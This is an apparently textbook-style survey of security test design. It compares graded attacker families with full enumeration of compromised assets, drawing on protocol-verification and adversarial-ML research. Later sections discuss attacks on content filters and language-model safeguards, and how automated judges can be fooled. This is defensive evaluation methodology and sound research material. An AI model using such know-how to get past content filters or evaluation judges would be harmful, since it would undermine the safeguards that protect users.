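The defender has to protect the assets that a largest safe set leaves out. Mittal and Thakkar focus on what must be protected, and define a trust as a set of assumptions, such as that a key stays secret or that a challenge is new. A weakest trust is enough for the protocol to meet its goal, but stops being enough if any assumption is dropped. They prove that the weakest trusts are exactly the minimal sets of assumptions that stop every minimal attack.

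The signed protocol has only one weakest set of trust assumptions, which is that A's key is secret and the challenge is new. The double-encryption variant has two such sets. Both require a new challenge, but one also requires the first key to be secret, while the other requires this of the second key. Neither set is weaker than the other, so the defender can choose which key to keep secret.

The defender can choose which assumption to keep only if some minimal attack set has two or more members. People usually expect a choice whenever either of two assumptions would stop some attack, but Mittal and Thakkar show that this is wrong. Suppose the attacker forges signatures from both A and B in the same run of the signed protocol. Keeping either key secret would rule out that run, but the attacker didn't need B's key to deceive B, so A's key has to stay secret anyway.

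Engineers argued over this kind of question after researchers found a flaw in PKINIT, a widely deployed extension of the Kerberos login protocol, in 2005. An insider could forward a client's request under the insider's own name and learn the session keys. The researchers proposed one repair and the standard's writers proposed another. Both stopped the attack, so they debated what each repair relied on.

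Mittal and Thakkar analysed the flawed protocol and the repair that the standard adopted, treating the server's and the client's private keys as the two assets. The flawed protocol failed even when both keys were secret. With the repair, a client could be sure of the server's identity as long as the server's key was secret, even if the client's own key was compromised. The client's key may still matter for other goals. Their model simplifies the repair and assumes that several random values are new.

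### Finding the minimal sets with fewer tests

A tester who already knew the minimal attack sets and the weakest trusts could confirm them with one test each. Mittal and Thakkar's program finds them by using the attacks a verifier reports to decide what to test next:

1. Start with no assumptions, so that everything on the list may be compromised.
2. Run the verifier. If it finds an attack, replay that attack with further assumptions to find out which of them would stop it.
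3. Work out the smallest sets of assumptions that would stop every attack found so far, and test those.
4. Finish when all of them pass.

If the verifier finds the replay when it tests the double-encryption variant with no assumptions, the program next assumes that the challenge is new. The verifier then finds the forgery that uses both keys. Two candidates remain, a new challenge with either the first key or the second key secret, and both pass, so the program has used four tests instead of eight.

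A single test against the strongest attacker, with everything compromised, can show that a protocol fails without revealing everything that needs fixing. For the signed protocol, this test finds only the forgery. The verifier, CPSA, adds activity by honest parties only when it needs to explain a message that the attacker could not have made. An attacker with A's key can produce the signature directly, so CPSA never looks for an earlier session to replay. The replay appears only when A's key is secret.

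If H is the number of minimal attack sets and W the number of weakest trusts, the program needs at most H + W tests, provided that every attack the verifier reports corresponds to a minimal attack set. Each test then either finds a new minimal attack set or confirms a weakest trust. If the verifier reports an attack that uses more compromised assets than it needs, the program may have to run extra tests. For the signed protocol, the program needed three tests when the condition held, but five when the verifier first reported the run with both forged signatures. The bound doesn't count the replays in step 2.

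The table gives the number of tests when the condition holds. The last two rows are artificial problems that use a simple check on sets instead of a verifier.

| Problem | Assets | Minimal attack sets | Weakest trusts | Tests by the program | Full enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed protocol | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Double encryption | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Ten separate pairs, either of which is enough for an attack when both members are compromised | 20 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,034 | 1,048,576 |
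| Any six assets are enough for an attack | 12 | 924 | 792 | 1,716 | 4,096 |

The saving depends on the number of minimal sets. With ten pairs, the program does about a thousandth of the tests that full enumeration would. When any six of twelve assets are enough, it still has to do more than two-fifths of the tests in a full enumeration. It also has to calculate the next candidates after each failure, which can take longer than the tests. On the corresponding problem with fourteen assets, the program did not finish within ten minutes, although full enumeration did.

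Mittal and Thakkar compared their program with full enumeration on 18 goals, covering ten protocols and their variants, with two to six candidate assumptions per goal. The two methods agreed on every goal. However, both used the same verifier, so both would have missed any attack that the verifier missed.

On these small problems, the program saved little or nothing. For the 13 goals checked with CPSA, full enumeration took 216 runs, while the program took 262, of which 41 tested candidates and 221 replayed attacks. The program was faster than full enumeration on seven goals, but no method took more than about a second and a half on any goal. CPSA often reported attacks that used more assets than they needed, so the program exceeded the H + W bound on eight goals. The evidence for large savings comes from the artificial problems, which had up to 80 assets.

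### What a complete enumeration can miss

Full enumeration covers every combination of the listed assets, but the list may be incomplete. The Needham–Schroeder protocol, a method for two parties, A and B, to identify each other, has a known flaw that an attacker can exploit without either party's private key. If the list contains only those two keys, the protocol fails in every combination. Mittal and Thakkar added assumptions that an attacker can't insert messages, or can't read them, on the channels between A and B. In a model with one session for each role, the protocol no longer failed if the attacker either couldn't insert messages going from A to B or couldn't read messages going from B to A.

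The answer changed when the model allowed two sessions for each role. Stopping inserted messages from A to B was no longer enough. The protocol also needed either a secret key for A or protection against inserted messages from B to A. Both the smaller and the larger model gave a complete table of combinations, but someone who relied on the smaller one would have trusted a protection that fails in the larger one. With three sessions, the analysis ran out of time.

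A protocol may also be safe on its own but not alongside another. Mittal and Thakkar combined the signed protocol with a service that signs different messages using A's key. Analysed separately, the two needed only A's key to be secret and the challenge to be new. When they ran together, no combination of assumptions on the list made both safe, because the attacker could take a signature from one and present it as a message from the other. Enumerating the assets of each system separately would not have revealed this problem. Labelling the two kinds of message, or giving the service its own key, solved it.

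Some combinations of assumptions may be impossible. For example, one might include the assumptions that a value is never sent and that it first appears exactly once. No run can satisfy both, so the verifier finds none and reports that the protocol meets every goal. An analyst should remove such combinations before counting how many the protocol passes.

### Combinations of knowledge in machine learning

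Machine-learning researchers have also described attackers as combinations, as in Biggio and Roli's scheme of sixteen possible attackers. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL: the features, algorithm and training instances it knows, and its leverage, meaning the features it can change. The first three are knowledge and leverage is capability. An attacker can also know or control only part of a dimension, such as half of the features, so this model allows many more than sixteen attackers.

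*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of this kind to sort 164 published attacks on image classifiers. Its four criteria are whether the attacker can query the target model, how much each answer reveals, how closely the attacker's own data resembles the training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. The first two criteria give four possibilities rather than six, because an attacker who can't query the model gets no answers. The last two give six, which makes 24 kinds of attacker.

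| Attacker's own data | No queries | Queries return a label | Queries return the top few scores | Queries return all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, little or none | studied | studied | one attack | studied |
| Unrelated, plenty | none | none | none | none |
| Partly similar, little or none | studied | none | none | studied |
| Partly similar, plenty | none | none | none | none |
| Same distribution, little or none | studied | studied | none | studied |
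| Same distribution, plenty | studied | studied | none | studied |

Half of the cells have no published attack. Suya and colleagues think that an attacker with plenty of partly similar data may be the most realistic, since anyone can collect images from the internet but few can get images from the same source as a private training set. They also note that many commercial services return only the top few scores.

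A classifier may still be vulnerable in an empty cell, because the attacker can ignore its extra data or scores and use an attack from a cell with less. Suya and colleagues demonstrated this for services that return only the top score. They adapted a strong attack to this setting, and with enough queries it did much better than the only attack designed for that setting. But an older attack that used only labels beat the adapted one most of the time. A tester who filled in this cell using only attacks designed for it would make the classifier look safer than it is.

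Comparing attacks from different cells can also mislead, since one may look better only because its attacker has more assets. ODS-RGF, which uses substitute models, needed an average of 1,242 queries, while the older Square Attack, which doesn't use them, needed 2,317. In a poster on the same work, Suya and colleagues report that a version of Square Attack with substitute models needed only 117 queries and succeeded every time, compared with 97.7% of the time for ODS-RGF.

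The shortcuts for protocols are harder to use here. To identify a largest safe set, a tester needs to know that no attack works. A verifier can sometimes prove this for a protocol, but experiments on an image classifier usually show only that the attacks tried did not work. The experiments also produce success rates rather than passes and failures, so the tester has to choose the rate at which the classifier counts as broken. An asset that raises the rate from 20% to 40% would be in a minimal attack set if the threshold were 30%, but not if it were 50%.

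A tester can generate many attacks without enumerating what attackers have compromised. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023) combined parts of known attack algorithms, such as loss functions and optimisers, to produce 576 attacks. Such a collection helps a tester find the strongest attack for a given attacker, but two of its attacks may involve exactly the same compromised assets and differ only in how they search for a harmful input.

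## One graded family and all combinations, applied to the same system

On a small enough system, a tester can run a graded family and a full enumeration and compare the results. This section uses one invented example. A company's content filter tries to stop users from sending a banned document, which they could send either as text or as a picture of the page. The filter has one check for text and another for pictures. Each check looks for certain features and gives each feature a weight, so the filter has four secrets:

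- a, the features the text check looks for;
- b, the features the picture check looks for;
- c, the weights in the text check;
- d, the weights in the picture check.

The attacker wants to get the document through by either route. It can read the secrets it has obtained, but it can't change them or infer other secrets from them. Suppose that an attacker gets past a check if and only if it knows both the check's features and its weights. The attack then succeeds exactly when the attacker holds both secrets in {a, c} or both in {b, d}.

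### Five tests in one order

In Biggio and Roli's sequence, attackers learn the features before the parameters. A tester who follows the same order here adds a, b, c and d in turn.

| Level | Secrets the attacker holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | blocked |
| 1 | a | blocked |
| 2 | a, b | blocked |
| 3 | a, b, c | gets through |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | gets through |

The filter first fails when the attacker holds three secrets, but a and c are enough. The tester never tries {a, c} alone because every attacker who has c also has b. The weakness of the picture check doesn't show up, because only the attacker at level 4 has d, and that attacker could already get past the text check.

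These results could lead the company to protect the wrong secret. The sudden fall at level 3 suggests that the filter relied on hiding c, and losing d looks harmless because it changed nothing. If the company guards c and neglects d, an attacker who steals b and d gets through. A fall at one level shows that the secret added there completed an attack, but other attacks may still work when that secret is hidden.

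The tester did not try {b}, but by monotonicity it is safe because {a, b} is safe. The five tests therefore settle six of the sixteen possible combinations and leave ten open. The test at level 4 was unnecessary, because the attack had already succeeded at level 3.

### The other 23 orders

Four secrets can be ordered in 24 ways. In 8 of these orders, the first two secrets belong to the same check, and the filter fails once the attacker knows both. In the other 16, the first two belong to different checks, and the filter fails at the third secret, because any third secret completes a pair. Two careful testers who use different orders could run the same attacks on the same filter and report different levels of first failure.

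With the lucky order a, c, b, d, the filter fails as soon as the attacker has {a, c}. But the tester has tried only a by itself, so c alone might have been enough. Testing in this order also determines the outcome for only six of the sixteen combinations.

The effect grows with the number of secrets. Suppose a larger filter has ten secrets in five pairs, and any complete pair is enough for an attack. In one order in nine, the first two secrets form a pair, so the filter fails once the attacker has two. In about one order in eight, the first five secrets all come from different pairs, so the filter doesn't fail until the attacker has six. A designer who knows the pairs could deliberately choose an order like this. The tester should therefore fix the order, and give a reason for it, before seeing any results.

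Published attacks on image classifiers suggest that the order in which a graded family adds information matters in practice too. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that the effect of one kind of information depends heavily on what else the attacker has. On ImageNet, an attack that used only the model's parameters succeeded 97.1% of the time, and one that also used the training data succeeded 97.82% of the time. Among CIFAR-10 attacks without the parameters, one that had only unrelated data succeeded 47.19% of the time, and one with the training data succeeded 92.62% of the time. A graded family would therefore make the training data look almost useless if it added the parameters first, but very useful if it added the data first. The comparison is rough because the attacks used different methods and the 47.19% comes from a single custom model, which Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider unreliable.

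### All sixteen combinations

Full enumeration doesn't depend on an order. The filter holds in nine cases and fails in seven.

| Secrets held | Filter holds | Filter fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty set | |
| 1 | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | |
| 2 | {a, b}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {c, d} | {a, c}, {b, d} |
| 3 | | all four sets |
| 4 | | {a, b, c, d} |

The row for two secrets determines all the others. The minimal attack sets are {a, c} and {b, d}. Counting the pairs themselves, four sets contain {a, c} and four contain {b, d}. One set contains both pairs, so there are seven failures. The other four pairs are the largest safe sets, and they and their subsets make up the nine safe cases. Testing the six pairs would therefore have settled all sixteen cases. The tester can't know beforehand which six tests to run, but can check afterwards that they are enough.

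To stop both attacks, the company has to protect at least one secret from each check. It can protect {a, b}, {a, d}, {b, c} or {c, d}. The best choice depends on cost, and Mittal and Thakkar point out that the number of things to protect is a poor measure of cost. If protecting a, b, c and d costs 5, 1, 2 and 4 units respectively, then {b, c} costs 3 and {a, d} costs 9. The list of sufficient protections doesn't depend on these costs, so the company can work it out once and choose again when costs change.

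Mittal and Thakkar built a security protocol with this structure. It combines two exchanges like the one in their double-encryption variant, each with its own pair of keys. An exhaustive search of the protocol gave the expected result for all sixteen combinations of the four keys. Their program found both minimal attack sets and all four protections in six tests.

Losses that are dangerous only together are common. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) gives the example of encrypted personal data and the key that decrypts it. A thief needs both to read the data, so an analyst who considers each loss separately might conclude that neither exposes anyone.

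### When a stolen asset also adds an ability

The filter's four secrets give the attacker only knowledge, so its capability is the same in all sixteen cases. Real assets may also add capability. Suppose the attacker obtains c by stealing a password that also lets it change the text check's weights. It can then set them all to zero and send the document as text, so c alone is enough to defeat the filter. The filter now fails in ten cases instead of seven, and every sufficient protection has to include c.

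The original five tests can't detect this change, because the filter still holds against {a, b} and still fails against {a, b, c}. As with the mail provider's administrator password, the tester would wrongly blame the failure on what the attacker had learned.

Full enumeration would show that c alone is enough, but not whether the attacker needed to read the weights or change them. A better list has separate entries for reading and changing the weights. *Threat Modeling for AI* similarly recommends listing each asset with the minimum the attacker must be able to do with it.

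Even when an enumeration covers every combination of the assumptions on its list, its results can depend on an unlisted attacker ability that is the same in every combination. Mittal and Thakkar checked all 64 combinations of six assumptions in a one-session model of the Needham–Schroeder protocol and found that either of two assumptions about channels was enough to protect it. When they let the attacker move a message to a different channel without reading it and checked all 64 again, only the assumption that the attacker couldn't insert messages from A to B was still enough.

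The secrets may not be independent either. If the picture check reads the words on the page and looks for the same features as the text check, anyone who steals a or b has both. Then {a, d} and {b, c} are also enough for an attack, and the sixteen combinations represent only eight different states of knowledge.

### How the number of tests grows

A graded family takes n + 1 tests for n secrets, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten secrets, the family takes 11 tests and all combinations take 1,024. If a tester needs a week to build a good attack for each case, that is 11 weeks for the family and almost twenty years for all combinations.

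These figures assume that an attacker either has a secret or doesn't. Grosse and colleagues observe that researchers often treat knowledge this way. If an attacker could also have half of any secret, the filter would have 81 combinations instead of 16, and a family that added half a secret at a time would have nine levels instead of five.

Other methods lie between the two. Mittal and Thakkar measured several of them on artificial problems made of separate pairs, which have the same structure as the four-secret and ten-secret filters.

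| Method | Four secrets | Ten secrets | What the tester finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded family | 5 | 11 | first failure in one order |
| Giving out secrets one at a time and taking back any that cause a failure | 5 | 11 | one sufficient protection |
| Mittal and Thakkar's program | 6 | 37 | everything |
| Smallest protections first, skipping larger ones that include a sufficient one | 11 | 813 | everything |
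| Full enumeration | 16 | 1,024 | everything |

Taking back each secret that makes the system fail requires no more tests than the graded family and is often more useful. On the invented filter, the tester gives the attacker a and then b, and the filter holds. Adding c makes it fail, so the tester takes c back and adds d instead. The filter fails again, so the tester takes d back too. The attacker is left with {a, b}, so protecting {c, d} is enough. Only the last test differs from the original family, because it uses {a, b, d} instead of all four secrets.

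This method finds only one protection, and which one depends on the order. With the prices above, {c, d} costs 6 units, twice as much as {b, c}, and a tester who found {c, d} would not know that a cheaper choice existed. On the 13 goals that Mittal and Thakkar checked with the CPSA verifier, this method was the fastest for ten and never gave a wrong answer.

### False alarms and missed attacks

So far, every test has given the right result. In practice, a tester may record a success that didn't happen, perhaps because an automated judge mistakes a harmless message for the banned document. Suppose that this happens in 5% of tests where the filter is really safe, and that the errors are independent. If a filter is safe in all sixteen cases, the chance of at least one false alarm is

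1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%.

If each test of a safe case independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, five tests of a filter that is safe in every case have a 23% chance of producing at least one. The invented filter is safe in only nine of its sixteen cases and three of the family's five levels, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 37% when all sixteen cases are tested and 14% when only the five levels are. Testing 1,024 safe cases would produce about 51 false alarms on average.

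The tester can reduce false alarms by repeating any test that reports a failure and counting only failures that happen twice. For the sixteen safe cases, this lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 56% to about 4%. This assumes the errors are independent. If the judge always misreads the same message, repeating the test with that message won't help.

Enumeration can also expose wrong results that a single family often can't. If the tester records a failure for {a} but finds {a, b} and {a, d} safe, the results contradict monotonicity, and at least one of them must be wrong. But a false alarm for {a, b} causes no contradiction, because every larger set that contains it really does fail. The tester would then report a third minimal attack set and reject {c, d} as a protection, so the company would lose a good option but stay safe.

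Missing a real attack is more dangerous. If the tester's attack on {a, c} fails when it should have succeeded, the results are again consistent, since all the larger sets are correctly marked as failures. But protecting only {b, d} now looks sufficient. A company that relied on this would leave a and c exposed, the two secrets an attacker needs to get past the text check.

Running more tests can also make each one weaker. A tester with 80 days could spend 16 days on each of the family's 5 levels, but only 5 days on each of the 16 combinations. The shorter time hardly matters for a verifier that checks each case automatically. But Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks on machine-learning systems had to be fitted to the defence by hand, so 16 hurried attempts may miss more than 5 careful ones.

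### Combining the two

A tester can start with a graded family and use its first failure to decide which other combinations to try:

1. Add secrets in a chosen order until the filter fails.
2. Remove secrets from that set one at a time, leaving out each one that the attack doesn't need. What remains is a minimal attack set.
3. Run a second order in which a member of that set comes last, so that the attack already found can't cause the first failure.
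4. If the filter fails before the last secret, reduce that set in the same way.

For the invented filter, the original order is a, b, c, d and the second is c, b, d, a. The tester already knows from step 2 that {b, c} is safe, so they start the second order at its third level.

| Test | Secrets held | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | holds | |
| 2 | a | holds | |
| 3 | a, b | holds | |
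| 4 | a, b, c | fails | some attack uses c |
| 5 | b, c | holds | the attack needs a |
| 6 | a, c | fails | {a, c} is a minimal attack set |
| 7 | b, c, d | fails | there is another attack |
| 8 | c, d | holds | the new attack needs b |
| 9 | b, d | fails | {b, d} is a minimal attack set |

The tester finds both attacks in nine tests but doesn't yet know that there are no others. Any other minimal attack set would have to leave out at least one member of {a, c} and at least one of {b, d}, so it would lie inside {a, b}, {a, d}, {b, c} or {c, d}. Of these, only {a, d} is still untested, so a tenth test settles all sixteen cases. Mittal and Thakkar's program chooses its candidates in the same way.

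Details of a successful attack can reduce the number of tests needed. If the attacker in test 4 sent the document as text and never used b, the tester can rerun the same attack without b. The tester is also less likely to miss an attack this way, since they already have one that works.

With a longer list, the tester may have to stop after the second order. The attacks found are real, but there may be others. If that order puts a last, for example, it can't reveal an attack that needs a but not c. If the company already has a protection in mind, one test is enough to check it. To see whether protecting {b, c} is sufficient, the tester gives the attacker a and d and tries to get the document through.

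### When to use each design

A graded family is the better choice when its levels match the order in which attackers would learn the secrets. Suppose the company plans to publish the features of both checks and then, a year later, the weights of the text check. Attackers will hold {a, b} after the first release and {a, b, c} after the second. The family shows that the filter survives the first release but not the second, and the company doesn't need to know about {b, d} to decide what to release. If someone could steal d between the releases, however, the levels would no longer match that order. That attacker would hold {a, b, d}, and the filter would fail before the second release.

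Sometimes the system itself fixes the order. If an attacker needs a to reach the server that holds b, needs b to reach the one that holds c, and needs c to reach the one that holds d, only the five levels can occur. Testing one of the other eleven combinations, such as {a, c}, would lead the company to worry about an attacker who can't exist.

*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) objects more generally to considering every possible way into a system. It recommends looking more carefully at the characteristics of attacks and the environment attackers work in. This favours a family built around likely attackers, especially when each test is expensive. But the value of such a family depends on how well the tester predicts those attackers. A tester who thinks of features as less sensitive than weights may find the order a, b, c, d natural, but a thief who broke into the picture team's computers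 would get b and d together.

Full enumeration suits a short list of assets that attackers could obtain in any combination, particularly if different teams or machines hold them. It is also the better design when a company has to decide what to protect, or when some assets add abilities and so cannot all fit in a sequence with a fixed capability. The tests must be reliable and use few enough resources to run many times. Verifiers for small protocols meet these conditions, which is why most published enumerations concern protocols.

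Many systems fall in between, where attackers must learn some secrets in a fixed order but not others. Suppose an attacker can steal a check's weights only after learning its features, but can attack the two checks independently. For each check, the attacker then has nothing, the features, or both features and weights, which leaves nine combinations to test instead of sixteen. The filter holds in four and fails in five, and those five still include both minimal attack sets.

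## How much should the tested attacker know?

A tester who builds a graded family spends most of the tests on attackers who lack some of the secrets. Many security researchers would skip those tests and give the attacker everything from the start. Their argument has three premises:

1. Secrets about a design leak.
2. A defender cannot check what an attacker does not know.
3. A defence that withstands the best-informed attacker withstands all the others.

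Carlini and colleagues take roughly this position on machine-learning defences. They think it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker has only black-box access to the model. They also see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in a 2017 paper testing detectors, but they now ask others not to cite the paper in support of that threat model.

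### Leaks take time

The design of a defence will probably get out eventually, because the people who build it change jobs, talk at conferences and publish papers. Secrecy still protects the defence until then, and whether that is enough depends on how long the defence has to work. A mail provider that changes its filter every week may need only a week of secrecy. Someone who publishes a disguised recording of their voice needs secrecy for as long as copies exist, because an attacker who learns the method in five years can still use it on the old recording.

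Defenders usually can't check what attackers know, because copying a file leaves the original in place and often leaves no trace. But they don't have to treat every secret as lost, since a file on one isolated machine is less likely to have leaked than a file that forty employees can open.

### What can serve as a key

Kerckhoffs's principle lets the defender keep a key secret, so even the best-informed attacker in a fair test may not know it. Carlini and colleagues say that, at a minimum, the defender should generally be able to replace such a secret easily after a leak, and an attacker who can query the system should not be able to extract any information about it.

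A cryptographic key also has too many possible values for anyone to guess. The invented spam filter's weights had only twelve possible arrangements, so they would make a poor key even if an attacker learned nothing from queries. The first two rows of the table are Carlini and colleagues' examples, and the others apply their conditions to parts of an AI system.

| Possible key | Can the defender replace it? | Can queries reveal it? |
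|---|---|---|
| Random numbers drawn afresh for each input | yes, automatically | no, because old numbers say nothing about new ones |
| One fixed random vector added to every output | yes | yes, by subtracting the expected output from the observed one |
| Weights of the five-word spam filter | yes, by retraining | yes, with six queries if scores are visible |
| Weights of a large language model | only by retraining, which can cost millions of dollars | seldom exactly, but an attacker may be able to train a working imitation |
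| Training data | not for a model already trained on it | partly, by testing whether the model has seen a given example |

Even a defender who can replace a model's stolen weights may gain little by doing so, because the old weights are likely to be a very good substitute for new ones trained on the same data.

Fresh random numbers meet both conditions but may not protect anything. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a randomised network that failed. The semi-informed attacker in the voice competitions fits Kerckhoffs's principle well, but a speaker can't replace the anonymiser's random choices once the recording is public.

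Most of what AI developers hide is therefore closer to a design than to a key. The main exceptions are passwords, signing keys and fresh random numbers. The top level of a test should give the attacker everything else, unless the defender can explain why another secret should count as a key.

### When the best-informed attacker does worse

The third premise follows from monotonicity, but only for the best possible attack. If the tester misses that attack at the top level, a pass there is weak evidence that the defence would pass at the levels below. Gilmer and colleagues call it hardness inversion when a defence looks more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker, such as when a white-box attacker does worse than a black-box one, and they treat it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete. For example, the stronger attacker's search may have got stuck at a point where every small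 change seems to make the attack worse.

Some defences disrupt the gradient that a white-box attacker follows. The harmful inputs still exist, but the attack can't find them. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows about the defence may recover useful gradients by querying the model and observing its labels. A tester who ran only the standard white-box attack would declare the defence safe from everyone, although an attacker with less access could beat it. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that three papers had already shown to be less robust than their designers reported.

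Even someone who cares only about the top level has a reason to test lower ones. If a less informed attacker does better, the top-level attack needs more work.

### What outsiders can reach

The best evidence that researchers assume too much access comes from Grosse and colleagues. Between April and July 2023, they ran an anonymous 43-question survey of people who work directly with AI models or data. They recruited unpaid participants through social media, professional contacts and online AI communities. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question. They asked each participant what third parties could access in one of the participant's AI projects, then compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack.

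About a third of participants (32.8%) let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, but gave no access to the training data or the model. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to anything, and only 1.8% gave access to everything. The conditions for a white-box attack on the finished model held for 4.1% of participants, compared with 34.6% for a black-box attack. These percentages are of the whole sample, including the quarter who left at least one access question blank.

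The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make. The last column shows how many of eleven black-box attack papers had attacks that needed a query count in each range.

| Queries allowed | Share of participants | Papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
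| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Most of the papers fall in a range of query budgets that participants reported less often than any other except the very largest. Their attacks can still be useful, since an attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against the 24% of systems that allow at least that many. Grosse and colleagues found that all six kinds of attack were possible against some of the systems. They recommend more work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

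The survey measured the access that organisations give, not the access an attacker could gain through theft or a careless employee. It relied on participants' own reports, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher. The sample came mostly from Europe and North America. It also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about public chatbots.

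Much of the mismatch also concerns queries, which are part of an attacker's capability rather than knowledge. A tester can accept the criticism by giving every attacker a smaller query budget, without assuming that any of them is ignorant of the defence.

### Attackers that match no real problem

Gilmer and colleagues object to assumptions about what the attacker can do, as well as what the attacker knows. Well over fifty papers on defending image classifiers had assumed that an attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes and found no convincing case.

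A common justification was that someone might subtly alter a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. An attacker could instead knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A driver avoiding traffic cameras could use a spray intended to overexpose photographs of the number plate, which would work even if people checked the pictures. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds that attackers have methods other than altering a model's inputs.

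Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for a classifier of handwritten digits. The defence had resisted many attempts by attackers who could change each pixel only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues instead drew a line across the image at a random angle. They needed a median of six queries to find an error, and they used no information about the model's weights, architecture or training data. A tester who gave the attacker full knowledge but allowed only small changes to each pixel would have missed this weakness.

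In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues used industry cases to criticise the kinds of attacker that researchers study. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's team could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that the most practical attacks on programs that detect network break-ins are simple changes made blindly, because outsiders can't see such a program's gradients and usually can't query it.

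This is good evidence about common attacks, but weaker evidence about rare, skilled ones. A defender who discovers a successful attack often can't tell how the attacker found it, and undiscovered attacks don't enter the record. An attacker without gradients may also reach the same result as one who has them, but more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that such an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, much like a gradient-based search, but it assumes this similarity without demonstrating it. If the assumption is right, gradients let a tester quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker would find eventually.

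*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* adds evidence from ordinary computer security. Attackers exploit only a fraction of the tens of thousands of known software flaws. Attack kits sold on criminal markets recently contained only three or four methods each, and attackers reuse the same methods for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale.

A typical attacker's own knowledge can also be a poor guide to the danger, because one expert can find an attack and sell it through these kits to thousands of people who don't understand it. A spammer who knows nothing about the invented filter would beat it by following a recipe to disguise "winner" and add "meeting".

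### When every defence fails

Testing only the top level also gives little help in choosing between defences that all fail there. This is a real problem for language models, since most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* failed. Suppose a company has to choose between two filters with the following made-up attack success rates:

| What the attacker knows | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
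| The design | 10% | 30% |
| The design and data similar to the training data | 60% | 40% |
| Everything except the key | 100% | 100% |

Attackers at the top level, who know everything, beat both filters, so neither is secure. That matters when the company decides whether to rely on a filter at all, but it may still need one, and this result doesn't help it choose between them. If q is the share of attackers with similar data and the rest know only the design, attackers succeed 10 + 50q per cent of the time against A and 30 + 10q per cent against B. A is better if q is below one half, and B is better if it is above.

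### The trouble with "realistic" attackers

Designers who are allowed to test against a realistic attacker instead of the strongest one may choose an attacker their defence can beat. Morio and colleagues criticise research on security protocols for this, saying that researchers too often call a threat model realistic only when they can prove security under it or stop its attacks by technical means. In the French COVID-19 app, for example, a central server decided whom to alert, so anyone who took over the server could send false alerts. The design could not prevent this, and the usual approach would have excluded a compromised server from the threat model from the start. The original test of the distillation defence, which allowed one query per problem, shows a similar danger.

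Morio and colleagues instead let a verifier search for attacks before they decide which ones are realistic. They start with the property they want, which has the form "if A, then B". Here, A means that a phone warns its owner, and B means that it really was near the phone of someone diagnosed as infectious. When the verifier finds an attack, they describe the whole class of similar attacks as a pattern, P₁, and try to prove that B holds or the attacker followed P₁. They repeat this until the verifier proves

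A ⟹ B ∨ P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ.

Every possible attack in the model then fits one of the patterns. A pattern can be specific, such as compromising one phone that was near the victim's phone at the critical time. Morio and colleagues argue that an operator can more easily check whether a particular pattern is impossible than whether a general threat model has left out something attackers can do. The risk of a specific pattern is also easier to estimate.

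Testers of AI systems usually can't prove that their list of attacks is complete. They can still publish results for every level of attacker knowledge and let readers judge which attackers are realistic.

### Language models make the top level harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models pose research problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than those posed by image classifiers. For image classifiers, automated attacks that used the model's gradients outperformed people, so the test that gave the attacker the most knowledge was usually also the hardest. For language models, people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. Text changes in discrete steps, which makes gradients less useful, and no formula defines a harmful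 answer. Attackers can also write anything they like, and those who have the weights can retrain the model.

A tester who has the model's weights may still fall far short of the strongest attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, for example, people with limited information did better than the automated search.

Measuring an attack's success is also difficult. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. An attack may also fool the judge as well as the model, which makes a strong attack look like a failure. A defence that used the same judge to block harmful answers would get a perfect score even if it let some through.

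Companies also update their models without notice. If a tester tests one level of attacker knowledge in March and the next in April, a change in the results may come from an update rather than from the difference in knowledge.

Rando and colleagues accept that layers of secret safeguards have protected users from harmful content, but they warn that secrecy prevents rigorous testing. They also warn that newer models may resist typical attacks better while remaining almost as vulnerable to the worst ones.

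### What reporting every level leaves open

Publishing results for every level of attacker knowledge lets one reader look only at the best-informed attacker and another compare how defences that fail against that attacker perform against less-informed ones. It also makes it harder for a designer to hide an unfavourable attacker, although the designer can still influence the results by choosing and ordering the levels.

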